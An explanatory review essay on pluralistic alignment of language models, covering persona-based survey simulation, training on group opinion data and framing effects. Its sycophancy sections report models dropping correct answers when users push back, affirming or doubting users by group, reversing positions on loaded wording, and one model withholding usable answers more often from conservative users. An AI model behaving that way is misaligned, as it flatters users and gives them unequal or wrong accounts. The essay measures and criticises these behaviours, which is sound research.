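The zeros for Overton pluralism reflect a real gap, at least in the works the review covers. Wu and Bodhwani suggest filling it by asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group finds defensible. Researchers could then test whether a model's answers distinguish views that most groups share from views held mainly by one. The zero for steerable pluralism is partly a matter of definition, because an instruction to argue from a utilitarian viewpoint steers a model without specifying a population that researchers could survey.

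A developer who names a population still has to decide how much weight each view should get. Suppose a chatbot gives equal space to every view on car-free streets. If its developer splits "expand with exemptions" into exemptions for residents and exemptions for deliveries, exemptions get twice as much space as any other view, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting views by the number of people who hold them avoids this problem but leaves small minorities with very little space. A developer can learn from surveys what people believe, but not which of these rules is fairer.

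### Did the persona bring the answers closer?

Wu and Bodhwani's steering test measures how much closer a persona brings a model's answers to the group's. If the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the improvement is 0.10, while a rise to 0.40 gives −0.10 because the answers have moved further from the group's.

We can apply the test to results from *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, by Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026). They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from anonymous records of what people had bought, reviewed or answered in surveys. The model then used 30 personas per group to estimate how people in various demographic groups would answer. The table shows the average total variation distance between these estimates and the real groups' answers on the General Social Survey.

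| Information in the prompt | Distance | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | |
| One fact, such as "You are male" | 0.151 | 0.018 |
| Persona from shopping records | 0.163 | 0.006 |
| Persona from film reviews | 0.169 | 0 |
| Persona from a survey on other topics | 0.184 | −0.015 |

The most detailed personas did worse than a single fact, and one kind did worse than no information. On another of the five surveys, even the single fact increased the distance, from 0.311 to 0.323.

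Beyond a positive result, Wu and Bodhwani would want the improvement to persist when the persona is reworded and to leave unrelated abilities intact. The human figures are also uncertain. If 100 members of a group split evenly on a yes/no question, sampling error alone typically shifts the result by about 5 percentage points, so an improvement of 0.02 on that question would mean little.

The test also needs a distribution of human answers, which may not exist for a persona defined by a value or a professional role. For a persona that puts people with limited mobility first, a better test would be to ask people who share that priority whether the model has applied it correctly.

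### Training on people's answers

Developers can build a group's opinions into a model by training it on survey results. Wu and Bodhwani's review includes a dataset for this, SubPOP, which gives the share of each group that chose each answer, not only the most common answer. Suppose 60% of a group says yes. A model trained only on the most common answer scores best by always saying yes. A model trained on the shares can minimise −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), where q is the probability it gives to yes. This expression is smallest when q is 0.6, so the training rewards the model for giving the minority's answer a probability of 0.4.

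Such training can only preserve the disagreement the survey recorded, so it can't recover an answer the questionnaire never offered. It also requires access to the model's weights.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, measured the effect of training models on a group's most common answers. They rewrote Pew questions as chat messages and generated replies that argued for each option. They then trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, to match the answers of each of 13 American groups. One method, supervised fine-tuning, uses only replies that argue for the group's most common answer. The other, preference training, also uses replies that argue for a different answer, and trains the model to favour the replies that argue for the group's answer.

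On new questions, the models' answers matched the group's most common answer about 40% of the time without further training. A one-line description of the group in the prompt raised this to 41%, supervised fine-tuning to 45% and preference training to 47%. Preference training raised the match with Democrats from 40% to 53%, but with Republicans only from 35% to 42%. The gap between the parties roughly doubled, although both had the same amount of training data. This doesn't prove that the method is unfair, because the groups' views may differ in how far they are from the model's defaults. But a developer who reported only the average gain would hide the gap.

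### Examples that fit together

Another remedy is to put examples of a group's opinions in the prompt, but developers may have no survey of that group to draw on. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a base model infer the examples. Their method starts with claims about what most people in a group would answer and labels each one true or false at random. It then changes the labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that make the labels easier for the model to predict from one another. The labelled claims go into an assistant's prompt before a new question about the same group.

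The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted what most people in a group would say.

| Dataset | No examples | Inferred examples | Examples from real survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (countries) | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA (American political groups) | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |

To test whether coherence mattered, Mahbub and Pei's team also made the labels less consistent with each other while keeping the same number correct. Prediction accuracy fell by several points on both datasets, which supports the idea that examples help more when they are consistent.

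But the method did not help every group. Accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. In the United States, it rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents, possibly because the method searches for consistency and independents have less consistent views. Personas already tend to give more consistent answers than people do, and this method could make that worse.

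A little human data can correct some of the failures. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues replaced the four inferred labels the model was least sure of with real ones. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. When money for a survey is short, it may be best spent on the questions where the model is least sure of a group's answers.

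### Personas built from values

A country's name or a list of demographic facts gives little direct information about a person's values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from real respondents' answers to ten World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, authority and tolerance. They turned each answer into a sentence worded to discourage wider assumptions, such as that a person who disapproves of homosexuality is conservative about everything else.

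Twelve models were tested on other questions from the survey in ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas came closer to the country's average answers than country labels or demographic personas did. The improvement was largest for countries that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana.

The models' answers still varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

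qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the original probability of option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. The correction sets β so that the average stays the same. The table shows the calculation for an invented question with a temperature of 2, which requires a β of about 0.34.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 3.95 |
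| Higher temperature | 6% | 6% | 13% | 61% | 13% | 3.68 |
| Higher temperature with correction | 2% | 3% | 10% | 65% | 19% | 3.95 |

The correction triples the variance in this example without changing the average. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature using people's answers to other questions, and the adjusted distributions matched people's answers much more closely. But the correction can't fix an average that was already wrong. It also makes each persona's answers more random, which may suit a poll but not a simulated person whose answers need to be consistent.

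### Evidence from the right survey

The personas in Lee and colleagues' study did poorly partly because the model had to guess each person's demographic traits from the records, and so put some people in the wrong group. Using the real traits to assign the personas generally brought the answers closer to people's. On the General Social Survey, for example, the distance for the other survey's personas fell from 0.184 to 0.159, which was still larger than the 0.151 for a single fact.

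Personas worked better when they drew on the survey they were meant to predict. Lee and colleagues built them from 80% of the General Social Survey's questions and people's real demographic traits, then tested them on the remaining questions. In three runs with different questions held back, the distances were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single fact, an improvement of at most 0.02. A survey organisation that already has answers to most of a questionnaire could build personas from them to estimate the rest, but a developer with only shopping records should probably leave the personas out.

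In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generate a varied pool of personas and weight them so that their combined answers fit known survey results, rather than matching personas to groups. Suppose 70% of the public says yes to one question and 40% to another. Persona A says yes to both, B says yes only to the first, and C says no to both. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reproduce both figures. Applying the same weights to the personas' answers to a new question then predicts how the public would answer it.

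On held-out questions from 14 Pew surveys, this reduced the error by 41% compared with ordinary prompting and cost about 80 cents per survey. The average squared error was still 0.014, which corresponds to missing an option's share by about 12 percentage points. The weights also don't show who holds a view. A weight of 0.4 for persona A doesn't mean that 40% of people resemble A, so the method is better suited to estimating totals than results for particular groups.

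### Does alignment to a group cause sycophancy?

Training a model on the answers a group prefers could also teach it to tell people what they want to hear. Zhao and colleagues tested their models for this with messages that did not name the group. In one test, a user doubted the right answer to a factual question or suggested a wrong one. In another, the user asked the model whether it was sure of its answer. The table gives averages over the four models and 13 groups.

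| Method | Matches group's most common answer | Accuracy lost when user misleads | Right answers changed to wrong after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 41% | 4.1 points | 13.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 7.6 points | 13.7% |
| Preference training | 47% | 5.1 points | 12.2% |

Preference training matched the groups best and reduced accuracy less than supervised fine-tuning did when the user was misleading. The comparison with the prompt is less direct because the prompt described the user instead of telling the model to answer as a member of the group.

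The third test used 200 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged that they were. Another model scored how warmly each response affirmed the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account and how much it hedged. After preference training, the Republican versions of all four models affirmed posters less than before, while three of the four Democratic versions affirmed them more. The Democratic versions also accepted posters' accounts less and, on the factual questions, gave up fewer correct answers when challenged.

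Group alignment increased some kinds of sycophancy in the models and reduced others. Many of these changes would cancel out in a single score.

Some of the changes may reflect the group views the models were trained to apply, rather than sycophancy. In one post, an employee had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor had accused him of taking advantage. A Democratic version of the model faulted the employer, while a Republican version stressed workplace rules. The closest item in their training data was a question about cutting working hours for family, on which the two parties had given opposite answers. Both versions may have applied their group's view of work and family. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once and used small models, so the differences between particular groups are uncertain.

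### Answers that follow the user's words

A model can also take a user's side without being asked. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of questions about the same policy, each worded in terms that a different political side prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The table shows how often changing the terms reversed the side a model supported.

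| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The average for closed models combines very different results. GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Keeping a model's weights private doesn't make it resistant to loaded terms. The free-text figures are rough, since the rate for open models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the answers.

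The two terms in a pair don't always mean quite the same thing. "Illegal" implies something about a person's legal status that "undocumented" leaves open, and a careful answer might reflect that. But the difference doesn't seem like a good reason for a model to reverse its position on the policy itself.

In another part of the study, where the prompt described the user, stated ideology had by far the largest effect on answers. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often gave no usable answer, and this happened more often for conservative users than for liberal ones.

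People who write a persona prompt are asking for a viewpoint, but these users had only described themselves or used their usual words. They couldn't have known that someone with different politics would have received a different answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their study can't show whether this adaptation grows over a conversation or changes what users believe.

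### Should a system infer a user's viewpoint?

There is a reasonable case for letting a system work out what a user wants from earlier conversations. Many people find prompts hard to write, and some can't describe their own preferences. Such a system could spare them the effort, and it might rely less on demographic labels, which predict individual opinions poorly.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a user's preferences from a few past choices between two chatbot responses (*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*). They used a model to generate possible reasons for the user's choices, keep the reasons that helped predict the user's other choices, and write a short persona from them. The prompt could also include some of the past choices.

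In tests by Ryan and colleagues, the best prompts correctly predicted 62% of users' new choices on one dataset and 58% on another, which focuses on values and controversial subjects. Random guessing would get 50%. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so a system might do better in everyday use. But with their largest model, a written persona alone worked no better than a prompt with no personal information, and the gain came from showing the model the user's past choices.

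It is also hard to tell what a choice reveals. A user who prefers a short answer defending car-free streets to a long one opposing them may support car-free streets or may just like short answers. If the system infers support and adapts later answers accordingly, the user will see fewer objections and have less reason to express a different view, so even a wrong guess could look more and more accurate.

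Users can read and correct a written persona, but on contested subjects it is still better to ask them their views. If a user mentions using a wheelchair, a system can reasonably explain how car-free streets would affect wheelchair users without assuming that the user opposes such streets. Users who want an argument from a particular viewpoint can name it.

### Disputes over values and errors of fact

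Whether a system should adapt its answers also depends on what people disagree about. A dispute over how much inconvenience drivers should accept for cleaner air is about values, and a system can argue from different values for users who ask it to. But whether shops on car-free streets lose customers is a question of fact, even if the evidence is mixed, so the system should give all users the same account of what happened to the shops.

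Many questions combine the two. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested questions with built-in political assumptions, such as that immigrants put pressure on public services or that they contribute to economic growth. Opposing assumptions moved the models' answers by an average of 1.14 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for opposing terms. Both assumptions may be true in the same country, so correcting false statements isn't enough. A system should check the assumption and add relevant facts that the question leaves out before setting out what people disagree about.

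A simulation of people's opinions should include their false beliefs, even though a chatbot that repeated those beliefs as advice would be wrong. If a quarter of residents wrongly think that a plan would ban ambulances, about a quarter of the residents in a faithful simulation should think so too. The report on the simulation should label this as a belief and state what the plan says.

### A chatbot asked for its opinion

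Overton pluralism, which means presenting the range of reasonable views, suits a chatbot asked for its opinion on a contested subject. The user will usually read only one answer, so sampling a view at random to match the population would hide the others. Answering from the user's supposed viewpoint would also hide other views, and the user couldn't tell.

Developers have to specify which public's views count and check the answers with people who hold those views. OvertonScore covers part of this check by measuring whether those people feel represented. Developers also need to test whether the answers are stable. They could ask each question in each side's terms, and again as a liberal user and as a conservative user, then compare which views appear, how much space each gets and which facts accompany them. The wording may reasonably differ, but a view or an inconvenient fact shouldn't disappear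 because of who is asking.

When a chatbot gives different users different answers, errors are easy to miss because each user sees only one version. Two neighbours could ask about the same local vote and get opposite accounts, each believing that a neutral source had confirmed their view. If the chatbot instead gives everyone the same incomplete answer, people who hold the missing view go unrepresented in a very large number of conversations.

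### A tool that drafts for one side

Someone who asks for a speech against car-free streets has already chosen a side, so steerable pluralism suits the request. The standard for judging the speech should come from people who oppose car-free streets, who may have little in common demographically. If the tool writes for one organisation, the standard is that organisation's own position.

The steering test can show whether the model chooses the same answers as supporters, but a draft also needs to give their reasons. Supporters should judge whether the draft makes the arguments they would make, and independent checkers should verify its facts. A draft may select true facts that help its side, but it shouldn't invent any.

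Developers should also compare results across sides. When Mahbub and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write for American political groups without giving it examples, an AI judge gave its answers 4.75 out of 5 for representing Democrats and 2.80 for representing Republicans. Adding inferred examples raised the Republican score to 3.88 and barely changed the Democratic one. An AI judge's scores are weaker evidence than ratings from real Republicans, but a gap that large would be a good reason to collect such ratings.

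A bad draft first harms the user, who may submit a caricature of their own position or leave out its best argument. Users who know the subject can correct the draft before anyone else reads it, but those who rely on the tool most, because they lack the time or skill to write, are least likely to notice the problem. If thousands of people use the same tool to comment on a proposal, officials could also mistake the arguments the model produces most often for the ones the public favours.

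### A simulated public consultation

A city that wants to estimate how residents would answer a consultation needs distributional pluralism, meaning that the model's answers match the distribution of answers among those residents. The simulation has to be accurate for each neighbourhood and group that the decision affects, as well as for the city as a whole, and it has to keep uncommon answers.

A small overall distance can hide the loss of such answers. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 70% of a group chooses one answer, 20% another and 10% a third. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a total variation distance of only 0.1, but it omits the answer that one person in ten gave. If those people are the wheelchair users on an affected street, the city may miss the most important objection to its plan.

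The only convincing way to validate the personas is to compare their answers with new ones from real residents on the same subject, broken down by group and with each group's size reported. Matching an older national survey isn't enough, because Lee and colleagues' personas transferred poorly between surveys. Pew's digital twins were still off by about 12 points on average, even though they were built from much richer records than most cities have.

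An error in a simulated consultation does more damage than an error in a draft, because the people it misrepresents never see the answers attributed to them and can't correct them. A real consultation also lets residents raise points that officials had not thought of and hold those officials to account afterwards, which even an accurate forecast of their answers would not do. Lee and colleagues warn against using simulation in place of real engagement, especially with hard-to-reach groups, and Abels and colleagues say that it should not replace public consultation.

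A city can still prepare by using simulated residents to help find confusing questions in a draft questionnaire or suggest objections for officials to look into. If the simulated answers for a group are especially uncertain, the city could interview more people from it, much as four real answers most improved the model's estimates for Nigeria.
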